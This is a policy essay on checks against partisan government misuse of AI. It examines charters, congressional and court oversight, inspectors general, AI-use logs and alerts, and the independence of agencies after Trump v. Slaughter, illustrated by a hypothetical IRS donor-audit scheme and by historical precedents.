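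These terms mainly stop the project from seeking political power for itself. A ministry could still use the project's model to run fake accounts before an election. To prevent partisan use, the charter would also have to restrict what the project does for its government customers. It could require the project to keep a record of every agency's requests, open to outside auditors, and to give the legislative opposition the same model at the same time as ministers.

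Someone outside the project would also need to enforce the charter. Forethought says it has seen no plan nearly robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules. Competing companies lose customers if they stop offering good products, whereas a single project could drop its obligations through a change of policy.

One possible enforcer is a group of allied governments. Forethought would give each a fixed number of votes, with larger countries getting more. The voting rule matters as much as the number of members. If the United States had 60 of 100 votes, its allies could not block anything it wanted under a simple majority, but a 67-vote threshold would force it to persuade at least one of them.

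Allies might not use their votes to protect the American opposition, though. They would have strong reason to object if the project threatened their own countries, but they might tolerate abuse within the United States to keep their access to the AI. They might also have no way of knowing about it. Bostrom suggests giving several countries digital keys, so that data centres shut down unless enough of those countries keep sending approval. He means this to deter the host government from seizing a company, but the keys could also give allies some power over a joint project. Even so, allies would probably be reluctant to shut down a valuable system over a suspected political slant.

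Outside auditors would therefore need direct access to the project's records. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want independent oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence, but they also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall. Outside auditors would be harder to find with a single project, because most experts would work for it. The charter could set aside money and computing power for outside researchers to test the project's models.

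Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, as a precedent. The expiry clause would need careful wording, because if only the charter lapsed, the project would keep its models and computers but lose its restrictions. A safer clause would end the project's authority to train and run models unless the members renewed it, and keep the restrictions in force. The first deadline should probably come early, while other developers could still take over the work.

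## Can legislatures and courts check an executive that uses AI?

Legislatures and courts can check an executive that misuses AI, but in the United States they tend to find out late. How closely Congress investigates also depends largely on which party controls it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January 2027 President Trump's opponents will be able to compel answers instead of only requesting them. They will also need a record of what officials told the AI to do, but American law does not clearly require every agency to keep one.

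### Auditing the opposition's donors

Suppose a White House aide has the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, use AI to look for mistakes in opposition donors' tax returns before an election. The system matches the public list of campaign donations to the returns, and several hundred donors get audit letters, each giving a genuine reason.

Something like this nearly happened in 1972. President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Walters showed it to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe.

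A 1998 law bans the kind of request Dean made. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7217* (2023) bars the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members from asking any IRS employee, even indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a "particular taxpayer". An employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's watchdog. Breaking either rule carries up to five years in prison.

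The law works only if somebody at the IRS receives a request and recognises it as one. An aide could suggest a new selection rule that in practice caught mostly opposition donors, and a court might decide that this did not concern any particular taxpayer. The ban does not cover the attorney general, or an IRS commissioner who acts without being asked. If a political appointee inside the agency typed the instruction straight into the system, no employee would have received a request, so nobody would have to report it.

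The executive also controls enforcement. Public Citizen's *Letter to DOJ et al* (2026) argues that the same law would forbid any settlement that stopped the IRS from auditing the president's returns. But an advocacy group cannot prosecute a crime. The Justice Department decides whether to do that, and it answers to the president.

### Who could find out?

The inspector general is probably the most likely to discover the scheme, because the office can read the system's instructions and interview the people who wrote them. In 2013 it reported that IRS staff had been picking out conservative groups' applications for tax-exempt status by searching for words such as "Tea Party". The inspectors had written evidence because the staff had recorded their search terms in a spreadsheet, but the report still came three years after the practice began. A later review found that the IRS had used left-wing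 terms too, and the Justice Department found bad management but no political motive.

An inspector general can recommend that an agency stop but cannot order it to. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head. In 2015 it found that the IRS had weak controls over how it chose nonprofit groups to examine, which raised the risk that the IRS would choose them for their political views. The GAO could test an AI system in much the same way. But it can't stop an IRS audit, and it can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. If officials matched donors to tax returns on a classified system, they could try to deny the GAO access.

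Congressional committees have more power. The chairs of the two tax committees can demand any tax return, so they could compare the donors the IRS audited with those it didn't. They can also call officials to testify under oath, and Congress can cut the budget of a programme it dislikes.

The main weakness of committees is delay. In April 2019 the Democratic chair of the House tax committee asked for Trump's tax returns under a law that says the Treasury "shall" provide them. The administration refused, and the committee received them only in November 2022, after the Supreme Court declined to step in. Democrats lost control of the House a few weeks later. A government that audited donors in the spring of an election year could lose every court case over the audits and still withhold the evidence until long after the vote.

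### What a court could do

A donor can refuse to give the IRS documents, and the agency must then ask a judge to enforce its demand. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Clarke* (2014) that taxpayers may question IRS officials about their motives if specific facts plausibly suggest bad faith. A judge convinced of bad faith could block the demand. But a donor who has only a single audit letter has no such facts. Officials' public attacks on Anthropic helped the company prove that the Pentagon had retaliated against it, but officials who targeted donors would presumably keep quiet.

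The opposition party could help by surveying its own donors, since it knows who they are. If the survey showed that the IRS had audited far more of them than usual, a judge would have a reason to let the donors question officials. The survey would be cheap and would not need the government's cooperation.

People who only suspect that software is searching their records have a harder time getting their case heard. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages.

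In June 2013, Edward Snowden broke the law by leaking a secret order for the phone records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer, so the leak gave it standing to sue by letting it show that the government had its records. In 2015, an appeals court ruled the phone records programme unlawful.

### Do parties matter more than branches?

James Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch, so that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that his account stopped describing American politics almost as soon as national parties formed. A legislator's career depends more on the party's success than on the power of Congress, so few legislators want to embarrass a president from their own party. On this view, elections determine how strong the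 checks are, because Congress checks the president much less when the same party controls both.

The record mostly supports the view that Congress investigates the executive more when the president belongs to the other party. By one Democratic congressman's count, House Republicans took 140 hours of sworn testimony on whether President Clinton had misused the White House Christmas card list, but only 12 hours on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib under President Bush, a fellow Republican. Parker and Dull (2009) studied congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004 and found that they were more numerous and lasted longer under divided government, mainly in the House. But David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) counted the most publicised investigations between 1946 and 1990 and found them about as common when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Parties have become more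 disciplined since then, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings.

The 2026 election is a good test. Republicans went into it with majorities of 53 to 47 in the Senate and 218 to 212 in the House (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). By 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56 to 44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

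*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers have promised to investigate. Until January, Democrats can do little more than ask for information. In November, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to Palantir and 11 other companies about the surveillance tools they sell to the Department of Homeland Security. The companies can ignore the letter, but once Democrats take over on 3 January 2027, a committee chair can send the same questions with a subpoena.

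In the donor case, the Democratic chair of a tax committee could demand the returns and the software's instructions, but the committee could not make the Justice Department prosecute anyone. Congress also could not easily change the law, because Trump would keep his veto, as National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) points out. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The new majority also has a motive to find scandals where there are none, and an honest tax official might have to spend months proving that a selection rule was innocent.

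Legislators do not always divide by party over the executive's surveillance powers. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has called Trump a "dictator" and promises "aggressive" oversight of his spy agencies. Yet after the election he urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before his own party took over, warning that a Democratic Congress would pass a "very different" version, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). Himes seems to care more about keeping the programme than about denying it to Trump. Some Republicans took the opposite side, and a short extension failed "in bipartisan fashion" in June, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

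Republicans in Congress have also defended Congress's control of the budget against their own president. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republican-led House appropriators called the wider plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. These disputes are about committees' powers and money, so they are weak evidence that the same Republicans would investigate the audits of Democratic donors.

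### Where the majority runs the government

In a parliamentary system, the majority party or coalition normally chooses the prime minister, so the legislative majority and the executive are almost always on the same side. Levinson and Pildes think the United States works similarly when one party controls Congress and the presidency, but without the rights that many parliaments give the opposition. In Britain, an opposition member chairs the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending with help from professional auditors. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up an inquiry. Congress could copy the German rule by letting a large minority issue subpoenas.

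Another advantage of parliamentary systems is that a governing party can remove its leader quickly. Conservative politicians forced Boris Johnson out in 2022 without an election or a trial. But they did so because he had become a liability to them, and a party might keep a prime minister whose misuse of AI was winning it elections.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how slowly legislatures and courts can check an automated system. From 2015 the government used software that estimated benefit claimants' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment from people whose earnings seemed too high. It wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2017 a committee of the Senate, which the government did not control, recommended suspending the scheme, but ministers continued it. When a claimant brought a test case in 2019, the government reduced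 her debt to zero, which removed her reason to sue. It conceded only when a second case reached court that November. A full public inquiry followed in 2022, after the opposition won an election.

Robodebt was not partisan, and its victims at least received letters demanding money. If the IRS audited political donors for partisan reasons, it could use the same tactic of dropping the case against anyone who sued.

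### The Church Committee and the surveillance court

The most thorough investigation of American intelligence agencies also took place under divided government. In December 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had spied on Americans. A Democratic Senate then set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate, while Gerald Ford, a Republican, was president. The committee's findings covered presidents of both parties.

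One of the abuses was COINTELPRO, a secret Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) programme against domestic political groups. The FBI had watched Martin Luther King Jr. and civil rights organisations partly to intimidate and weaken them (Brown, 2026, *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now*). Walters had refused Dean's list, but the committee also found that between 1969 and 1973 others at the IRS had opened intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and had started some tax investigations for political reasons.

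Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Presidents had claimed that, for national security, they could wiretap people in the United States without a warrant. The Act made them apply to a new secret court for approval. The chief justice picks the court's judges from the ordinary federal courts. To approve a wiretap, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

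In most cases, only the government appears before the court. From 1979 to 2012 the judges approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. These figures may understate the court's scrutiny. Its presiding judge reported that in three months of 2013 the government substantially changed about a quarter of its applications after questions from the court. Since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government in important cases.

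A judge who hears only one side relies on that side to be accurate. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. He then reviewed 29 other applications. Supporting files were missing for four, and he found apparent errors in all the other 25. The Justice Department later said only two of those errors mattered and neither would have changed the outcome.

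Secrecy also let the court approve a very broad reading of the law with nobody to challenge it. From 2006 the court allowed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden exposed and the appeals court ruled unlawful.

The closest match to the donor audits is an FBI analyst's search for about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, revealed in a surveillance court opinion of April 2022. It was part of more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of messages collected under Section 702. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but government lawyers found that only eight of the names or other identifiers had a strong enough foreign link to justify a search. Nobody has shown that the analyst had a partisan motive, but a partisan official could have given the same explanation.

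Justice Department reviewers could find that search because the FBI's system logged it. The bureau then tightened its rules, for example by requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and its searches for Americans' information fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. That is good evidence that logs and outside pressure can change an agency's behaviour. It also shows how much oversight relies on the executive reporting on itself. The public learned of the donor search only in 2023, and in 2025 the FBI closed the office that had monitored compliance.

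### Logs, alerts and people who talk

Forethought wants its proposed logs of government AI use to count as federal records, so that officials could not legally delete them at will. People can request federal records, but agencies can withhold classified material and private tax details, so donors named in a log might never see it.

Auditors could find a large scheme without reading any instructions. Suppose that 50,000 people gave money to the opposition, and the IRS normally audits 0.4% of people with similar incomes. About 200 audits would be normal, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 30 either way. If the IRS audited 400, the pattern would be obvious. But if officials targeted only the 1,000 largest donors and raised the number of audits from the normal 20 to 30, the scheme would be harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a total that high about one time in 50,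 so the total would not prove that officials had targeted those donors.

To catch the smaller scheme, the log would have to record who instructed the system, what the instructions were and which data it searched. A copy should go straight to the GAO or another body outside the agency, because an official who could edit the log could remove the evidence.

A second AI system could send Forethought's automatic alerts. It would read the written records that AI leaves of its work and report anything suspicious to a congressional committee or a court like the surveillance court. This could be much faster than waiting for an inspector general. But if the agency decided what counts as suspicious, it could leave out searches for donors. A committee chair from the president's party might also ignore an alert, so sending it to the committee's senior members from both parties would be safer. A court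 may be less suitable because judges decide cases and have no staff to investigate a stream of warnings.

Forethought also proposes letting whistleblowers in national security jobs speak to Congress more freely. An intelligence employee with an urgent complaint usually has to go through an inspector general and the agency's head to reach Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, although the inspector general had judged it urgent and credible.

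Tax officials already have a better route, because they can take confidential returns directly to the tax committees if they believe the returns reveal misconduct. Two IRS investigators did so in 2023, alleging that the Justice Department had slowed an inquiry into President Biden's son. Republicans had just taken the House and were eager to listen. This may be the most useful protection against the donor audits, but only if someone who understands the scheme still works at the agency.

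Committees also need people who can understand a model's records. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Forethought recommends reviving it, as well as offering fellowships for technical experts and training for judges. More than two dozen House members from both parties have started an AI caucus that plans to assess incidents quickly, according to Lau and colleagues. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a single select committee on AI because it would take work from their committees. Without a select committee, the tax committee might learn about the audits while another committee knew about the software, and neither would see the whole scheme.

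### What Congress did in 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of that year's main proposals on government use of AI. Most were in the annual defence bill, which attracts many unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. The previous defence act, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, but that team works inside the department.

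| Proposal | Where it was | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the data and logic that weapons systems use to select targets | Senate committee's defence bill | Under negotiation |
| A register of AI failures and near misses | Senate committee's defence bill | Under negotiation |
| A ban on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Senate committee's defence bill | Under negotiation |
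| More specific limits on domestic surveillance | Separate bills by Democratic senators | Left out of the committee's text |
| Notice to Congress of serious security risks at the Pentagon's AI suppliers | S. 5601 | Introduced in September, not passed |
| Monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans under Section 702 | House bill to renew Section 702 | Senate refused to take it up |

The Senate committee's text would make several existing rules harder to drop. For example, the rule on human judgement over autonomous weapons is currently Pentagon policy, which the department can change by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Republicans accepted most of the wording from two senior Democrats. But the bill would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds.

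The full Senate did not debate that text in the summer because a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. After the election, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

Section 702 expired in June, but the surveillance court's orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that some senators wanted to add a renewal to the defence bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected, partly because AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They wanted a separate debate in which Congress could require a warrant for searches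 for information about Americans.

None of these proposals would have done much about the donor audits. The rule on targeting records comes closest, since it would preserve the reasons for a machine's choice, but it applies only to weapons. A law for the IRS could require the same record for every audit that software recommends. It could also extend the 1998 ban to selection rules and to instructions officials give directly to an AI system.

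### Would oversight slow down defence?

Forethought concedes that its rules could delay the government's adoption of AI, and takes this seriously because protecting democracy is pointless if the country then loses to a foreign rival. This objection is strongest against rules that require permission before each use, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a committee. It is much weaker against rules that only require records for somebody to read afterwards.

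Keeping the records would be fairly cheap. If agencies made a billion requests to AI systems every day and each took up 10 kilobytes, a year's logs would fill about 3,650 terabytes. Storing that much costs roughly $75,000 a month at ordinary commercial prices, though secure storage would cost more. Theft is a bigger concern, since a complete record of what the military asks its AI would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy. Keeping the most sensitive logs on separate systems would reduce the damage from any one theft, but it would also make them harder to audit.

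Requiring permission need not cause dangerous delay. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a wiretap immediately and apply to the surveillance court within seven days. A similar rule could let the military use AI in a way that normally needs approval, as long as the military explained the use within a week.

Tax enforcement has no comparable emergencies. The IRS normally has three years to examine a return, so it could easily wait a week for an outside auditor to check a list of names its software had chosen.

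## Can an independent body keep AI out of a governing party's hands?

An independent body could help, but in the United States a body that can enforce rules is no longer assured of independence from the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, without giving a reason. The same reasoning probably covers most strong AI regulators that Congress might create. The leaders of a body that only investigates and reports are more likely to be protected from dismissal, but someone else would have to act on its findings.

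### How lawmakers make a body independent

Lawmakers mostly rely on five protections: staggered terms, party limits, for-cause removal, separate funding and limits on who may give the body instructions.

Staggered terms stop a party from filling every seat after one election win. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors who serve 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years. A president would normally fill two seats in four years and need eight years to appoint a majority. But governors often leave early, which gives a president more seats to fill.

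Party limits are meant to give the opposition seats on a commission. At the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), no more than three of the five members may come from one party, but the president does not have to appoint anyone from the other. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's only two Democrats. His press secretary said "No" when a reporter asked whether he would appoint any Democrats to such commissions (Washington Times, 2025).

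An even split has a different weakness. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has room for three members from each party and needs four votes for most decisions, so neither party can easily use it against the other, but either can block an investigation. By May 2025 Trump had dismissed one member and others had left, so the commission had too few members to vote on cases.

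For-cause removal rules protect officials who make decisions the president dislikes, though a president may look for a pretext to dismiss them. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over claims that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. If a president can dismiss governors for any past mistake, they may avoid offending the president even if no dismissal ever happens.

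Separate funding stops a hostile legislature from withholding the body's money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it every year. But this did not protect the bureau from its own leadership. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had made acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

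Limits on direction are meant to stop politicians from privately telling the body what to decide. The US federal energy regulator, FERC, restricts private contact with outsiders about pending cases. E&E News' *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* reports a dispute over whether that restriction still binds the president. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, says the restriction rests on due process and still applies, while the lawyer Ari Peskoe can imagine a president calling it unconstitutional. Independent agencies must now also send major rules to a White House office before adopting them. National Law Review points out that the president can enforce this requirement by dismissing an agency head who refuses.

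Most of these protections therefore depend on for-cause removal, because a long term, a separate budget or a rule against taking orders does little to protect an official who can be fired without cause.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It made an exception for independent agencies in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), holding unanimously that Congress could forbid a president to dismiss a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner over policy, as Franklin Roosevelt had done. The justices reasoned that the FTC aided Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power. Dozens of agencies came to have similar protection.

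The Court later narrowed the exception. In 2010 it rejected a double layer of protection from removal for the board that oversees company auditors. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not give such protection to the sole director of an agency with substantial executive power. It applied the same rule to the head of the housing finance regulator a year later, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Neither of the decisions on single directors changed the rule for commissions with several members.

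Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats Trump dismissed from the FTC, sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the FTC's for-cause removal provision violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues them in federal court, so the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except that an agency with no executive power may fall outside this rule.

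The decision formally applies only to the FTC. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The justices did not say whether a president can also directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency head appoints. An article in Lawfare warns that the opinion's broad language gives the administration an argument for removing even ordinary staff. If that argument succeeded, a president could dismiss a tax official for reporting an improper request, or an engineer for finding political bias in a government chatbot.

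Roberts did leave some room for watchdogs, contrasting the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. If an office only read the logs of government AI and reported to Congress, its leaders might be protected from dismissal, especially if it sat in the legislative branch beside the GAO, Congress's auditor. But it could not fine an agency or stop a tax audit. Congress may now have to give up strong powers for such a body if it wants the body's leaders to be protected.

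### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could keep her job while her lawsuit continued. It held that the law protecting governors from dismissal without cause is constitutional. Before dismissing a governor, a president must explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to reply. Courts can then review the reason, which must be fairly serious and cannot be an excuse for appointing somebody more agreeable. The justices did not decide whether Trump may eventually dismiss Cook.

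The Court based the exception on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which influenced the money supply and were largely free of presidential control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court might look for a similar founding-era precedent before protecting other officials from removal. That would weaken the case for a "Federal Reserve for AI", since it is hard to think of an eighteenth-century institution that resembles one.

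The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. The question seems fair. The Court protected the central bank because politicians would be tempted to abuse its powers, and that reason applies at least as well to AI that can be used to watch voters or argue with them.

Even with new legal protection, an AI agency would lack some of the Federal Reserve's practical defences. If investors suspect that politicians have forced the bank to cut interest rates, they can sell government bonds, which raises the government's borrowing costs within hours. Nothing similar would warn the public that an AI agency was quietly helping the governing party. The Federal Reserve itself has not always escaped pressure. President Nixon never had to dismiss its chair, Arthur Burns, but White House tapes recorded him urging Burns to expand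 the money supply before the 1972 election.

### Could a president take over the Sanders commission?

Under the Sanders bill, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's half of the shares in large AI companies. The bill's defenders could argue that the commission would vote shares as any investor does, and that the Treasury, not the commission, would write the rules companies must obey. On this view, the commissioners would exercise no executive power, so the president could not dismiss them at will.

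This argument would probably fail. Under *Slaughter*, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and the commission would use public property to push companies towards five goals that Congress had set. The history of the national banks does not help the argument much either. Private shareholders chose 20 of the 1816 bank's 25 directors, while the president appointed the other five and could remove them. Commissioners whom the president nominates to represent the public are much more like the president's five directors.

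If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, the rest of the bill could survive, because courts usually strike out only the unconstitutional removal clause and leave the agency in place. The fund would still hold half the votes in every large AI company, but the president could fire the people casting those votes for any reason. Congress could guard against this by adding a clause that suspends the fund's votes if the protection is struck down.

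Congressional leaders supply the lists of candidates, so a president whose party led both chambers could dismiss all seven commissioners and replace them with allies. If the opposition controlled Congress, the president could still empty the commission but would struggle to refill it with allies. Bednar and Phillips (2025) warned the Supreme Court in a brief that at-will removal would let presidents "disable or restructure commissions". An empty commission could not vote the fund's shares, so private shareholders would regain control.

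The limit of four commissioners from one party is also uncertain. *Slaughter* did not rule on party limits. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that the decision makes them open to challenge, and National Law Review considers the question unsettled. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the decision effectively ends the requirement for a bipartisan FTC. That seems right in practice, whatever courts say about the limits, because a president could appoint four loyal commissioners, dismiss the other three and leave their seats empty.

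One remedy the Congressional Research Service lists is to require more than a simple majority. If the Sanders commission needed five votes to act, and no more than four members could share a party, the president's four could not act alone, but they could still block action. Deadlock is fairly safe in a body that votes shares, because a party could not use the fund to slant a chatbot. It would be a serious failure in a watchdog, because a party that was misusing AI could continue. A watchdog's rules should therefore let a small minority, or even one member, open an inquiry and publish the findings.

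### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried public ownership of a powerful technology under civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it, though companies and universities ran most sites under contract.

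Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from one party, so the minority could hold eight of the 18 seats. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This gave legislators from both parties a right to hear about the programme, which they hadn't had during the war. The committee hired expert staff and could write legislation, which joint committees normally can't.

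The arrangement achieved a lot. The commission built up the national laboratories and the nuclear arsenal, and helped start the civilian nuclear power industry. At first it kept custody of the bombs, so the armed forces depended on civilians for access. Presidents transferred most of the weapons to the military during the 1950s. The committee often pushed the executive to move faster, for instance on nuclear submarines.

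There is no well-known case of a party using the nuclear programme to spy on its opponents or win votes. But an atomic bomb is of little use for either, so this is weak evidence about AI.

The commission was also less independent than its rules suggested. In 1948 a Republican Congress extended all five commissioners' terms by two years instead of confirming President Truman's nominees for staggered terms, apparently hoping that a Republican president would soon choose their successors. In 1954 President Eisenhower, who wanted to limit the growth of a public power company, told the commission to buy electricity from a private group known as Dixon-Yates. Most commissioners had doubts, but the commission signed the contract. Democrats won Congress that November and investigated, and Eisenhower cancelled the deal in 1955 after it emerged that a government adviser had a conflict of interest.

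Independent commissioners can also abuse their power. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to uphold the removal of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. He had opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, disliked him. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed Strauss information about his talks with his lawyers. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

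The conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power eventually ended the commission. A 1954 law let companies build reactors and required the commission to both encourage the new industry and keep it safe. In 1956 the commission allowed construction of a reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers thought nobody yet knew enough to be sure the design was safe. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the public was not harmed. In the early 1970s, hearings revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

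Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. It abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. Critics thought the committee had become too supportive of the industry it oversaw, and other committees wanted to take over its work.

A public AI developer would face the same conflict if it also judged whether its models were safe or politically neutral. Even the government's present testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is named partly for promoting innovation. Congress separated promotion from regulation in nuclear power, but the new regulator could not keep its independence. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

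The most useful part of the precedent is the committee's right to information. A president cannot dismiss members of Congress, so *Slaughter* does not weaken a joint committee. An AI version could require agencies to tell both parties which models they have and what they use them for. Congress could set up the committee by itself, but imposing that duty on agencies would require a law, which the president could veto. The committee would also need to rotate its members so that they did not spend decades defending the same programme.

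### Who would oversee AI now?

The Trump administration's arrangement, which combines a voluntary White House accord with Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, depends on the executive. Clayton serves at the president's pleasure, and as Director of National Intelligence he also oversees the spy agencies, which are among the most likely to use AI in secret. The auditors hired under the accord would examine the companies, not the government.

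OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress give the federal testing center a stronger legal basis by making it permanent. The center would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet member. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would also have to undergo annual audits by independent firms and publish the center's findings.

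Denying the center a veto would prevent a president from using that power to hold back a company that had fallen out of favour. But the independence OpenAI describes is fairly limited if the director answers to a politician whom the president can dismiss. The evaluations would cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but not a ministry's use of a model against its rivals. A company that sells to the government might also prefer a regulator without a veto.

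States could provide oversight that a president cannot simply dismiss. Voters in about half the states elect an auditor, and some auditors belong to a different party from the governor. In 2023 New York's elected comptroller examined New York City's use of AI and found that the city had no effective system for governing it. An auditor could check a state tax office or benefits chatbot for political favouritism in the same way. But state auditors have no right to inspect the federal tax agency or the Pentagon, and a state under one party's control may have an auditor who is unwilling to investigate.

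States can also regulate the developers, as California, New York and Illinois have begun to do. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt these states' main requirements and then override state laws that address the same risks from frontier AI. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but it would leave enforcement with federal officials who answer to the president. As a compromise, Congress could set a single rule and let state attorneys general enforce it, as it has done with some consumer protection laws.

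Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would rely much less on any government regulator because, he argues, a central one would struggle to keep up with the technology. The government would instead license several private bodies to check whether developers met a high standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and Ball proposes safeguards against bodies that compete by being lenient.

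A governing party would find several private certifiers harder to capture than one agency, because the president would not appoint or dismiss their managers. But an administration that could withdraw certifiers' licences might threaten one whose report embarrassed the government. Congress could reduce that risk by having a court decide on withdrawals. Developers might also favour the least demanding certifier, much as banks could shop around for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

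The legal protection Ball proposes could even make partisan use slightly easier. Government agencies are customers too, and a certified developer that faced no lawsuits over an agency's misuse of its model would have one less reason to watch for it. Certification would be more useful against this if it required developers to record and report suspicious government requests, and denied the protection to those that ignored them.

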